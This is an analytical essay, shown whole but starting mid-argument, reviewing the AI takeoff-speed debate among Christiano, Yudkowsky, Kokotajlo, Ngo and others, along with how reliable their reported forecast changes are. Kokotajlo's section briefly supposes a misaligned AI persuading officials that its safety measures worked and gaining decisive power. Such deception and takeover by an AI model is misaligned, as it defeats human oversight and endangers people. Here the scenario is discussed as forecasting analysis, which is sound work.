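Christiano replied that much of the economy is open to change, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. He thought some places might refuse to build, but that the whole world was unlikely to. Cotra pointed to work that regulators and customers hardly see, such as chip design, software and shipping logistics, and noted that Google was already using machine learning to manage its own computers. Christiano expected AI to be used mostly to improve AI hardware and software. He thought those industries might make up 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over its own development.

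Cotra and Christiano seem to have the stronger case on this point. Regulation can explain why AI does little for housing or medicine, but it doesn't explain well why AI would do little inside a technology company. Yudkowsky conceded some of this, saying that if AI were helping throughout chip manufacturing, with nothing else holding production back, that help would matter more to an explosion than he usually imagined.

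They also disagreed about whether anyone could still surprise the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky said Christiano's view required that nobody could spend $1 billion on the true path to AGI before someone else had spent $100 million on it. Inventors often make progress outside the areas that get most of the money. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of spending on transport, and the team behind AlphaGo was a tiny part of the software industry. Christiano agreed that large jumps happen where few people are working, but he thought they become much rarer as a technology grows more valuable. He expected total investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before AGI.

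Christiano said the first conversation mainly changed his understanding of what Yudkowsky believed. He had assumed that someone who expected a world-ending AI to appear suddenly would expect the same of very profitable AI products. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought institutions would block such products. This made his position consistent but removed many of the early signs that could have counted for or against it.

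### Two hours or two years

AlphaGo came up repeatedly, because Yudkowsky thought it had caught people who reasoned like Christiano by surprise. On 14 September Christiano had called it a jump of only a few years. When he worked through the numbers a week later, his estimate rose. DeepMind's strongest Go system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year:

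3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress, made in about 5 years, so 11 years ahead of the trend

Christiano and colleagues record him subtracting at least two years for the extra computing power used in play, and noting that games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the gap. He first suggested seven to nine years, then settled on about ten. AI Impacts had said that a substantial jump in recent AI would make it expect jumps near AGI more strongly, so this was a real concession. But Christiano still attributed the jump to DeepMind's resources and did not change his forecast.

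Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaGo either. He said that skilled forecasters had given it about a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and he had not disagreed at the time. He counted its success as evidence for his side because reality had turned out more extreme than the position he had defended against Hanson. Christiano found this frustrating because he thought the record of Yudkowsky's way of thinking was no reason to prefer it if it had not led to better predictions.

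Cotra then asked how long AI might take to go from below human ability to far above it. Christiano said "no way" to two hours and thought two years was likely. Yudkowsky was open to anything in that range. They agreed that an AI that could explode in two years would come before one that could explode in two hours, so the remaining question was how much earlier it would come.

Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to complete an explosion might halve each year. Two years is about 8,800 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings. At that rate, an AI that needed two years would exist about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and would have finished its explosion long before the faster AI arrived. Even if the time halved every three months, the gap would be more than three years, which is still long enough for the slower AI to finish first.

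Yudkowsky did not expect the smooth change that Christiano did. According to Cotra's summary, both thought that an AI below some threshold would never produce an intelligence explosion on its own, however long it ran. Yudkowsky thought the first AI above the threshold would need only a short time to produce one, while Christiano thought it would need a very long time and that later AIs would need less and less. Nobody can test this disagreement on existing systems if they are all below the threshold.

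### What became of the bets

Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on almost anything, including the revenue of coding models, wages, benchmark scores and the cost of computing. He said he was tired of Yudkowsky claiming that reality kept surprising people like Christiano without saying in advance what would happen next. Yudkowsky answered that they would both predict the next few years by extending existing trends. He expected some trends to break upwards, but he did not know which.

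Christiano and Yudkowsky considered betting on whether revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would rise smoothly or in jumps, but they could not agree on how to measure it. They also discussed whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if clearly caused by AI, would fit Christiano's view much better than his own. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only if the world ended first, so he could never collect his winnings.

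Yudkowsky and Christiano also had trouble finding a testable disagreement about architecture. Yudkowsky predicted that a language model would need at least one major design change, beyond an increase in size, to reach a deeper kind of intelligence. Christiano expected larger models and modest adjustments to be enough. He proposed several possible changes to find out what Yudkowsky would count as major, and Yudkowsky said most of them would qualify. Christiano pointed out that by this standard the field was already making more than one major change a year, so the prediction could not distinguish their views.

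With Cotra, they did name some observations that would favour one view or the other. The table lists the main ones from Christiano and colleagues.

| Observation | View it would favour | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A company prepares to build a factory that can copy itself, including its chips and raw materials | Christiano's | Yudkowsky |
| Spending on a single AGI project passes $50 billion | Christiano's, weakly | Yudkowsky |
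| Spending on a single AGI project approaches $10 trillion | Christiano's, by perhaps 20 to 1 | Yudkowsky |
| AI looks very capable but adds little economic value | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |
| The AI industry as a whole grows slowly | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |
| Performance breaks sharply from its usual relationship with model size | Yudkowsky's | Cotra |

Yudkowsky kept looking for evidence on both sides. On 19 October 2021 he posted something he considered "an iota of evidence for Paul". Two weeks later, in another conversation with Christiano, he brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play. He thought that, if the reports were true, EfficientZero falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

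Christiano and Yudkowsky turned only one forecast into a recorded bet, which came out of the comments on their first discussion. It was about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for the world's best secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano first put the chance at less than 4%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. After looking at recent problems and medal thresholds, Christiano raised his figure to 8%, and he recorded the forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. His final terms, as quoted in the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, covered the four competitions from 2022 to 2025 and also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

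The stake was credibility. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or 1 bit

If no AI did, Christiano would gain much less, since 0.92 / 0.84 is about 1.1, or 0.13 bits.

In July 2025, models from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reports that OpenAI's model sat two exams of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Yudkowsky and Christiano had been inconsistent about whether the deadline was the end of 2025 or the start of that year's competition, and Christiano told Manifold users that he preferred to count only an AI built before the competition. The difference matters little in practice, since OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony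 and Google DeepMind followed on the Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Neither man appears to have published a formal settlement, but Yudkowsky's forecast was clearly the better one.

OpenAI's Olympiad gold medal result is better evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive than about whether it will arrive in a jump. Christiano had written in advance that an early gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. OpenAI presented the result as the latest step in a series. Its models had moved from problems that take the best humans about six seconds to ones that take a minute, then ten minutes, and then the hundred minutes of an Olympiad problem. Progress was much faster than Christiano expected, but there were intermediate systems, as he had predicted.

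### Did Yudkowsky hold his view or restate it?

One LessWrong commenter asked whether Yudkowsky's later remarks still rested on the argument he had made before 2012. There is a good case that they did. In 2021 he still relied on three points he had used against Hanson in 2008: feedback from self-improvement, the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and the ability of one project to outpace everyone else. He told Christiano that he had already done a more careful analysis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 paper on the returns to investment in intelligence. He also described the essay as a repeat of Hanson's side of the old debate. The range of takeoff times he gave, from hours to two years, was much the same as in 2008.

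Yudkowsky seems to have argued for a sudden jump differently in 2021 than he had in 2008. In 2008 he relied mainly on self-improvement, and thought the comparison between chimpanzees and humans only "lightly" suggested a threshold. By 2021 he was using that comparison as major evidence that a small change in design can produce general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero had also persuaded him that AI could improve very fast without redesigning itself. His claim that regulation would keep AI's early effects from showing up in world output was new too, since it answered a test that Christiano first proposed in 2018.

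He had also become more explicit about what he did not know. He told Christiano that his more confident predictions were about what happens once AI is well above human level, and he compared the period before that to turbulence in the atmosphere. He said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years later, AI had become a big deal without reaching AGI. He had never given a probability for a sudden jump, so there is no earlier figure to compare this with, though it may look like a retreat to someone who remembers him predicting that nothing much would happen before the jump.

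The evidence best fits the view that MIRI researchers kept the same conclusion while their mix of reasons for it changed. Yudkowsky did revise some of his beliefs about AI. He told Christiano that the years from 2015 to 2020 had gone further in his own direction than he had predicted, "which sure is a case of me being wrong". This revision took him further from Hanson but gave him no reason to move towards Christiano.

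## Who moved only part of the way, or toward a sudden jump?

Christiano's 2018 essay moved at least one reader in the opposite direction from the one he intended. After one commenter wrote that the post had moved them toward continuous takeoff, another replied that it contained many good thoughts, but that they had "updated away from continuous take-off due to conservation of evidence". The second commenter, apparently Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and rationality, hoped to write up their own view carefully later. A participant in the 2019 thread about rebuttals named Mowshowitz as someone who had said he would like to write a rebuttal.

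### When a good argument disappoints

Mowshowitz became less confident in continuous takeoff after reading Christiano's essay. He already knew roughly what Christiano believed, but he had expected him to make a stronger case for it after a lot of thought and effort.

This can be sound reasoning. Let H be a hypothesis and E some evidence that may or may not turn up. The laws of probability require that

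P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The probability a person gives a hypothesis H today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might give it tomorrow, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a convincing essay would raise someone's confidence in H, an unconvincing one has to lower it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives continuous takeoff a 40% chance. She thinks a careful author's essay arguing for it would convince her 80% of the time if takeoff will be continuous and 40% of the time if it won't. She then has a 56% chance of finding the essay convincing. If she does, she should raise her estimate to 57%, and if she doesn't, she should lower it to 18%.

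How far her confidence in continuous takeoff should fall depends on why the essay disappointed her. A reader who has misunderstood an essay will find it unconvincing whether or not its conclusion is true. If the chance of disappointment is 55% when continuous takeoff is right and 60% when it is wrong, her confidence should fall only from 40% to 38%. This may apply to Mowshowitz, who wrote that he had probably misread Christiano's model because it did not seem plausible as he instinctively read it.

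He also had reasons that did not depend on his expectations. He thought Christiano had often failed to answer the arguments for a jump, or even to understand them as he did, and the essay had pointed him to some good arguments for a jump that he had not fully considered. He was especially interested that Christiano did not intuitively grasp the idea that understanding can suddenly "click", because his own understanding works that way.

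Christiano replied that people who know his views should move away from them half the time when they hear his arguments, so he supposed he shouldn't be upset. This is roughly right, though the rule only requires the average change to be zero. In the example, slightly more than half of such readers would move toward his views, and the rest would move away by a larger amount.

Christiano also hoped that these readers were usually moving closer to his view in their own thinking and just deferring to him less. Suppose a reader's own estimate of the chance of continuous takeoff is 20%, Christiano's is 80%, and the reader weights the two equally, for an overall forecast of 50%. The essay raises the reader's own estimate to 35%, but after seeing Christiano's reasons, the reader gives his opinion only a quarter of the weight. The overall forecast falls to 46%, even though his arguments partly persuaded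 the reader.

The user who asked for rebuttals in April 2019 applied similar reasoning to the other side. The longer nobody published a good response to Christiano and AI Impacts, the less likely this user thought it was that believers in a sudden jump were right. But silence is weaker evidence than a disappointing essay, because people who have a good answer may be busy, as Bensinger said MIRI's researchers were.

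### A threshold in learning how to learn

Lukas Gloor, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, answered the same question at length in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019). He explained why neither piece had wholly convinced him, but he reported no change in his forecast. He did not count himself among the explicit proponents of a hard takeoff, and he had never tried out his intuitions on anyone. He also hoped that readers who found his sketch unconvincing would not become much more skeptical of a hard takeoff as a result. Mowshowitz had drawn that kind of inference from Christiano's essay.

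Gloor distinguished a mind's peak abilities from its potential to learn. A Stone Age baby raised today by a loving family and given a good education might well become an ordinary modern adult, but Stone Age adults would have been hopeless at most modern tasks. Gloor therefore thought a small change in learning potential could make a huge difference to a mind with a rich culture to learn from. An AI in the Stone Age would have had few tools and little to read, but one that arrives now has the whole internet. He compared this to a hardware overhang, with accumulated culture in place of unused computing power.

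He thought an AI would gain little from reading everything indiscriminately, because it also has to tell good ideas from bad ones. He imagined copying his 12-year-old self into a computer and giving the copies 1,000 years to read the internet and produce something useful. He thought they would probably fail. Copies of his 19-year-old self would probably fail too, but they had some chance of being extremely useful, because they might be mature enough to divide up the work and revise their plans as they learned. He didn't know whether success would increase gradually between those ages or appear quite suddenly.

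A toy model shows how a sudden jump could happen. Suppose a learner sorts some share of ideas correctly, and each round of study increases that share's distance from 50% by a tenth. A learner who starts at 51% sorts almost everything correctly after 41 rounds, while one who starts at 49% ends up getting almost everything wrong. A learner who starts at 60% needs only 17 rounds to get almost everything right. The change would therefore look more abrupt from outside if the first AI past the threshold were well past it, but Christiano would expect someone to build one that is barely past it.

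Gloor considered the obvious objection that people who read books about self-improvement rarely become dramatically more capable. He suggested that people have usually picked up most good advice already by watching others, but lack the ability to make the best use of it. An AI that had just crossed the threshold would be getting this advice for the first time. This defence is reasonable and explains why the threshold would be hard to see in people, but it gives little evidence that one exists. Gloor called part of his reasoning highly speculative.

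Gloor also made a simpler argument that requires no threshold. Developers do not release a new leading system every day, so even smooth progress reaches the world in steps. If abilities double every ten days, two systems released two months apart differ by a factor of about 64. Gloor thought a two-month lead might be enough for one project to gain decisive power, especially if advanced AI helps attackers more than defenders. AI Impacts' evidence that technologies rarely leave their trends does not count against this argument, because it assumes that progress stays on trend. It only requires progress to be very fast around human level, which Gloor found plausible but did not try to show.

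### Richard Ngo's small change

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo says that writing the essay moved him slightly towards "very fast takeoff". He was examining Christiano's reply to the human–chimpanzee argument. Christiano held that evolution was not selecting for culture, whereas developers will select for usefulness. This reply works only if some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and if humans continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. Ngo gave these conditions probabilities of 50% and 30%.

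Christiano argued that evolution did not select for culture in chimpanzees because culture benefits groups more than individuals. Ngo found this hard to square with altruism, which also benefits groups more than individuals but evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives. He wondered why a little culture had not spread in the same way if it would have been even more useful to chimpanzees than altruism.

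Ngo thought researchers could miss an important idea for a long time because they understand so little of what goes on inside a neural network. Christiano argued that shifts in what gets optimized happen within single training runs but not across the whole field. Ngo replied that alignment failures had also appeared only in isolated cases so far, yet many researchers expect them to become more serious as systems become more general.

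Ngo also acknowledged a point in Christiano's favour in a footnote to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. An AI with serious gaps can still be useful because people can do the parts of a job that it can't, whereas an animal has to be good at everything its survival depends on. The economic value of AI should therefore grow more smoothly than the abilities of an evolving species.

One reader asked why Ngo had moved so little. If Christiano's reply needs both claims to be true and they are independent, the chance that it works is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. The reader therefore thought Ngo should be about 85% confident that Christiano was wrong. Ngo had said that the two questions were closely linked, so the 85% is not exact. If the claims are as closely linked as these figures allow, the chance that both are true rises to 30%, which still leaves a 70% chance that the reply fails.

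Ngo answered that he was now arguing several levels below the original question. At each level he had become less confident that he was arguing about the right question, and he had left out more of the other considerations. Someone who is 80% sure of having the right question at each of four levels is only about 41% sure of having it at all four. The reader had also allowed that the chimpanzee comparison might be a bad guide to AI for reasons Christiano never gave. So Ngo could reject Christiano's reply and still learn only a little about takeoff.

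Rohin Shah thought the first of Ngo's questions was the wrong one. He said there obviously were simple changes that made chimpanzee-like animals better at culture, since humans evolved. He gave the example of a physicist who studies abstract algebra only when research calls for it, then learns it quickly because they already know other mathematics. Their ability in algebra would jump while their ability in physics rose steadily. He thought it would be odd to call the late start in algebra an oversight, because the physicist had never been trying to learn it.

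Ngo replied that evolution was always selecting for fitness and that culture eventually proved very good for fitness, so it was also fair to say that evolution had optimized badly. Shah accepted that this was not wrong but did not find it useful for predicting what developers will do. He thought people were far better than evolution at long-term planning.

Shah and the reader who had calculated the 85% disagreed about which answer to the question about chimpanzees would favour a jump. The reader thought it was "no", because that would mean culture becomes useful abruptly for any animal. Shah had thought it was "yes", because AI developers might then stumble on similarly simple changes. The reader decided that Ngo had been too quick to make so much depend on the question.

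Ngo thought that settling his disagreement with Christiano would change little about AI safety work. Even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than most people outside the field expect. Ngo wanted someone to compare both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts with the view he attributed to Hanson, that AI will only move the economy onto a steeper exponential.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo, a main author of AI Impacts' historical investigation, moved in both directions. A commenter in the 2019 thread, apparently Kokotajlo, wrote that Christiano's and AI Impacts' pieces had not persuaded them much but "did make me update away from fast takeoff", and promised rebuttals some day. Kokotajlo later recalled planning a line-by-line response to both pieces that he never wrote. Like Mowshowitz, the commenter found the case for gradual takeoff unconvincing, but unlike him, moved toward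 it. Both reactions can be reasonable if Mowshowitz had expected a stronger case than he found and Kokotajlo a weaker one.

Kokotajlo later said that Christiano and AI Impacts had persuaded him that a gradual takeoff was possible and deserved serious consideration, but not that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were probably wrong.

Kokotajlo's early argument, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), was that a single project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even without a sudden jump. He argued this from historical cases, in response to people who often told him that it could never happen because sudden jumps are rare. He took a "soft takeoff" to be something like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. If a country thirty years ahead of the others during the Industrial Revolution could have dominated the world, then a lead of three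 years would be enough at ten times the speed, and less than four months at a hundred times.

Within a few months of writing "Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage" (DSA), Daniel Kokotajlo found that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed". In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he recommended leaving the post out of LessWrong's best of 2019, improved the argument and revised his overall view. Any such argument assumes that leads last about as long in calendar time while everything else speeds up. If rivals can also use AI to invent, copy and spy ten times faster, a one-year lead might shrink to little more than a month, and the leader would gain no extra advantage.

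Kokotajlo argued against measuring takeoff by world output because he thought the event that matters most is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This argument does not depend on the length of leads. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster economic growth, but different abilities might cause each, and one might take longer to follow than the other. To transform the economy, AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to build factories and test products. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could still help a political faction take power by advising it. An AI with the wrong goals might only need to persuade officials that its safety measures had worked.

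Suppose inventions take five years to show up in world output, but a dangerous AI takes only one year to become unstoppable. If companies invent very profitable AI in 2030 and someone builds the dangerous system in 2033, the point of no return comes in 2034 and growth doesn't accelerate until 2035. People would have seen several years of rapid progress and had time to worry about it, so Kokotajlo would call this takeoff slow. But if research also sped up enough to take growth straight from 3% to 300% a year, the same takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test.

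Conversely, a government might requisition a country's largest computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI would be too expensive to transform the economy quickly, but it might be clever enough to overcome anyone who opposed it. World output could then double over four years before it doubled in one, even though the decisive event had come suddenly.

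He offered European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. This is a good reply to anyone who expects to see a warning in economic growth in time. It is weaker evidence for a sudden jump, because the conquests took about two centuries and he advised against relying heavily on such comparisons.

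Kokotajlo thought it would be better to define slow takeoff by what the world is like just before the point of no return: whether there have been smaller failures to learn from, whether many different AI systems and projects exist, whether most people are alarmed, and whether the world has already become strange. These conditions are harder to measure than world output, but they are closer to the reasons Shah and Garfinkel found gradual takeoff reassuring.

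### What pushed Kokotajlo toward fast takeoff

In a 2021 comment on Christiano's discussion with Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo complained that both sides, and his own writing, had relied too much on comparisons with past technologies. He wanted more models that trace causes and effects step by step, and tentatively offered as an example his *What 2026 Looks Like*, which imagines the following years one at a time. He wrote that such work was so far pushing his intuitions towards "Yep, fast takeoff is more likely". He also called his thinking on the subject "super inadequate".

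Kokotajlo explained how his forecast depended on dates. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view implied that world output would double in 2029, that it would already have doubled between 2025 and 2028, and that growth would probably be accelerating by 2021. Kokotajlo saw no sign of that acceleration. Anyone who agreed with him had to doubt either that AI would come so soon or that takeoff would be slow. He said Ajeya Cotra mostly doubted the early date, while he mostly doubted the slow takeoff.

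Both responses can be rational, as another invented example shows. Two forecasters each give slow takeoff a 50% chance and treat it as independent of when AI arrives. The first gives an 80% chance that human-level AI will come within ten years, and the second gives 20%. Both then rule out the combination of AI within ten years and a slow takeoff. The first should lower the chance of slow takeoff from 50% to 17%, and the second only to 44%. They now disagree about takeoff, although they agree about the economy and started with the same takeoff forecast.

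Kokotajlo still expects AI to advance very soon. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a recent interview, report that his median date for takeoff is the end of 2028. He now uses "takeoff" to mean the full automation of AI research. But he doesn't think a fast takeoff has to involve a discontinuity. He had written that continuity was the wrong question, and that people should ask how long AI takes to go from unimpressive to dangerous. So his 2021 comment is good evidence that he moved toward a short takeoff, but weaker evidence that he moved toward a sudden jump.

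### Christiano's own revision

Christiano appears to have come to see fast takeoff as more likely, but extremely abrupt takeoff as less likely. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, someone who is almost certainly Christiano wrote that he gave fast takeoff, as judged by world output, a 30% chance when he wrote his essay and would now give it 40–50%. Almost all of this probability was now on outcomes close to the boundary between slow and fast. His probability for much more abrupt scenarios, in which powerful AI arrives almost as if by teleportation, had kept falling and was now below 10%.

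He thought AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year, which is about the rate at which a smooth rise starts to fail his test. He expected several things to slow this growth. People and AI working together produce more than they would separately, so AI should raise total output before it can replace anyone. Research also needs computers and experiments, so doubling the number of researchers does not double the results. And investment in AI can't keep growing so quickly once it reaches tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

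On the other side, he noted that few people do AI research, while AI systems might do mostly that. AI could then start to speed up its own development when it matched the labour of millions of people, long before it matched the billions in the whole workforce. If AI labour tripled every year, it would take a little over six years to grow from the equivalent of one million workers to one billion. Research could therefore accelerate well before most of the economy changed, which makes it harder for world output to double slowly first.

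Christiano had moved further from Yudkowsky on whether one system will suddenly be far ahead of everything before it, though he would count as moving closer if judged only by whether he expected a "fast" takeoff.

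## How reliable are these statements as evidence of changed forecasts?

Christiano gave enough detail to show that his forecast had moved in two directions at once. Most people who reported a change wrote only a sentence or two. Even a sincere report that short can mislead readers about what the person originally believed, what changed and why.

### Learning what the words mean

Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to a sudden jump, 50% to a rise over several years, and 20% to a rise over decades. If she thinks "slow takeoff" means decades, she will say it has a 20% chance. Once she learns that Christiano's definition includes both kinds of rise, she will say 70%, even though her forecast hasn't changed.

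Raemon, who drew the graph under Christiano's post, had long misunderstood "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI was further away, and complained about the term in 2024 in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Christiano happened to expect both a later arrival and a smoother rise, which made the two easy to confuse. Raemon thought the term had wasted a lot of time on LessWrong and would soon mislead policymakers too.

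The comments suggest that Raemon was right about the confusion. One reader was apparently used to saying "soon" and "far away" where others said "fast" and "slow". Another pointed out that some people use "slow takeoff" to mean one lasting more than ten years, while others mean more than six months. A poll on replacement terms ended with nine pairs, including "smooth" and "sharp", which Raemon had suggested.

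Someone could truthfully report moving to "smooth takeoff" while expecting almost no time to respond. One commenter, who thought a smooth, short takeoff before 2029 was pretty likely, imagined that the first superintelligence takes 10³⁴ computing operations to train and the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³, or about a third as many. The two systems might then arrive only a year apart even if progress were perfectly smooth. But another reader of Raemon's post had understood slow takeoff as a reason for optimism, because people would have time to fix problems as AI gradually became more powerful.

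Christiano's claim that slow takeoff means more change, sooner, is also easy to misread. In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky called this phrasing "disingenuous", because people who expect slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come further in the future. Astral Codex Ten makes the opposite point, that the curve for a slow takeoff is higher at every date than the curve for a fast one. That is true if both curves reach powerful AI at the same time. For example, a smooth rise that ends in 2040 might start to transform the economy in 2035, five years before a sudden jump in 2040. But someone who expects the smooth rise to end in 2060 might not expect the transformation to start until 2055. The reader who said this point had helped move them toward continuous takeoff may have had either comparison in mind.

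Sammy Martin, a LessWrong contributor, argued in 2020 that the change in opinion was smaller than it looked. The philosopher Will MacAskill had said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many of the most prominent people no longer made Bostrom's arguments. Martin believed that the old and new arguments had a lot in common, though he thought it would be a bad sign if they shared little besides their conclusion.

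Martin thought Christiano accepted Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim that an AI above human level could improve itself very quickly. Christiano had said safety researchers roughly agreed that progress would already have exploded by the time AI reached human level. Someone who expects continuous takeoff can still agree that a superhuman AI would rapidly improve itself if it were placed in a world with no other AI.

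The older argument doesn't settle how progress speeds up before AI reaches human level. It implies a sudden jump only if one also assumes that AI just below some threshold gains almost nothing from trying to improve itself, while AI just above it gains a great deal. Martin thought people had become less confident in this assumption but still accepted the rest of the argument.

In a reply drafted for his newsletter, Shah agreed that the debate was mostly about the path to powerful AI, but he thought the path was "a pretty important question" with many consequences. Martin's own examples support Shah. If abilities increase in small steps, slightly weaker AI systems can supervise slightly stronger ones. This approach would probably fail if abilities jumped, so researchers would need a method that works the first time.

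Someone who lowers their probability of a sudden jump from 70% to 30% has revised their forecast, even if they still expect extremely fast progress once AI reaches human level. Martin's argument therefore narrows down what people changed their minds about, but it doesn't show that they only changed how they described their views.

One of Martin's readers asked how anyone could tell, after an AI had gained total power within a millisecond, whether it had improved discontinuously or just very fast. Martin answered that the distinction is more useful for making predictions than for describing the past, because it depends on which existing trend is supposed to continue. Two people who both report moving toward continuous takeoff may therefore be extending different trends. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Soares and Grace also had to explain to each other what they meant by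 "discontinuity".

### Remembering an earlier view

Garfinkel remembered a strong feeling a few years before 2020 that AGI would probably arrive suddenly and soon. He said people even wondered whether to start a PhD in machine learning, since they might finish too late. Max Daniel did not remember anyone seriously suggesting this. He remembered only a joke to the opposite effect from 2016, when Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, dodged a question about dates by saying there would be time to finish a PhD. Daniel thought he and Garfinkel had both attended an event on AI strategy in late 2017 or early 2018, and he did not recall sudden emergence being an especially common view there.

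Garfinkel was "a bit fuzzy" about his own earlier views, but thought they differed at most slightly from the mood he described. He was therefore partly inferring them from his memory of the group, which he said might be exaggerated. If it was, he may also have overestimated how much his views had changed.

People can also misremember what changed their minds. Daniel recalled a lot of talk in the summer of 2017, including among staff at key organisations, that the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk" had been replaced. If he was right, some people had changed their minds at least five months before Christiano published his essay. They may have heard his arguments in conversation first, or they may later have credited the essay because it was the best statement of a view they already held.

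### Moving with the group

A person can drift toward colleagues' opinions and only later learn the arguments for them. Daniel saw a lot of what he considered excessive deference in 2016 and 2017. Some people studied brief, cryptic remarks at length because they had heard third-hand that the remarks came from someone important. He also recalled people around him being excited that "people at OpenAI" expected AGI soon, though it wasn't clear who these people were or how soon they expected it.

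Garfinkel also thought that people had deferred too much and had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were. Someone might therefore have adopted a confident forecast of a jump that few of those members held, then dropped it after learning what they actually thought. That person's forecast would really have changed, but not because of any argument about takeoff.

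Erik Jenner, a PhD student in AI safety, published *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years* after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, so his case falls outside the 2017–2022 period. He had become even more confident in a "pretty continuous" takeoff because it seemed increasingly clear that AI would do a lot of useful work before it could take over the world. He said research experience contributed most to his changes of view overall, followed by reading, talking to people in Berkeley, and thinking some things through.

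A commenter replied that almost all of Jenner's changes in view were what one would expect from someone trying to fit in better with a pleasant group of people working on AI risk. The commenter suggested that Jenner had come to believe he lives in a world where working together on small improvements is worthwhile, which is more motivating, but did not accuse him of copying anyone.

Jenner agreed that he had moved toward the views of particular people, including Christiano and the staff of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He found it hard to tell whether their arguments had changed his mind or whether it was mere exposure to their views or a subconscious wish to fit in. He thought he had good reasons for his changes, but that exposure had probably played some part. He also said that he had adopted some of his earlier views from his group without much questioning. For example, he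 had assumed that AI would lead either to everyone's death or to utopia, and was very surprised when he first read Christiano arguing that misaligned AI might well not kill everyone.

The commenter's social explanation is hard to refute because, when the people making the arguments are a researcher's colleagues, good arguments and social pressure would both move the researcher toward their view. The best evidence against it comes from people who moved away from the views of those around them. Kokotajlo came to think fast takeoff more likely after helping to write AI Impacts' historical investigation, although AI Impacts had found the arguments for a jump unconvincing. The April 2019 comment, probably Shah's, also fits the social explanation badly, because deference to people who disagreed was slowing the writer's change of view.

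Social pressure would make someone's stated reason for changing their forecast less reliable, but a person who changed their forecast only because their friends did has still changed it. People joining or leaving the field can't explain a change in one person's forecast.

### Who speaks up

On LessWrong, users nominate older posts that mattered to them for an annual review, so the review tends to draw more comments from people who think a post changed something than from people who were unmoved by it. *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the LessWrong version of Christiano's essay, received four favourable comments of this kind.

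This can greatly distort a count. Suppose 1,000 people read an essay and 20 of them change their forecasts because of it. If a quarter of those 20 say so in public, and one in 200 of the other readers comments, each group will produce about five comments. About half the commenters will then report a changed forecast, though only 2% of readers changed theirs.

Selection can also hide changes, because some people revise a forecast and never write about it. People known for a confident view may be especially reluctant to announce that they have dropped it. The April 2019 thread was a request for rebuttals, so it invited reports in the other direction. These selection effects don't make any particular person's report less likely to be true, but they mean the reports can't be used to estimate what share of the field changed its mind.

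### Grading the cases

The table grades each person on five points: whether they recorded their earlier view at the time, whether the date of their statement is known, whether they named an argument, whether they said how far they moved, and whether their work visibly changed. "Recalled" means the only evidence for an earlier view is the person's later memory of it. A dash means the person reported no change to measure.

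| Person | Direction | Earlier view on record | Dated statement | Named argument | Stated size | Change in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Gradual | No | 2019 | Partly | In words | Partly |
| Garfinkel | Gradual | Recalled | 2020 | Partly | Partly | No |
| Reader persuaded about chimpanzees | Gradual | No | Unconfirmed | Yes | No | No |
| Raemon | Gradual now plausible | Recalled | Unconfirmed | Partly | No | No |
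| Nominator who praised the graph as a "main update" | Unclear | No | 2019 | Partly | No | No |
| Kokotajlo, first change | Gradual | No | Unconfirmed | Partly | No | No |
| Kokotajlo, second change | Fast | Partly | 2021 | Yes | No | Partly |
| Mowshowitz | Sudden jump | No | Unconfirmed | Yes | No | No |
| Ngo | Very fast | No | 2020 | Yes | In words | No |
| Christiano | Fast, but away from extreme jumps | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes | In numbers | No |
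| Gloor | No change | No | 2019 | Yes | – | – |
| Soares | No change | No | 2018 | Yes | – | – |
| Yudkowsky | No change | Yes | 2021 | Yes | – | – |

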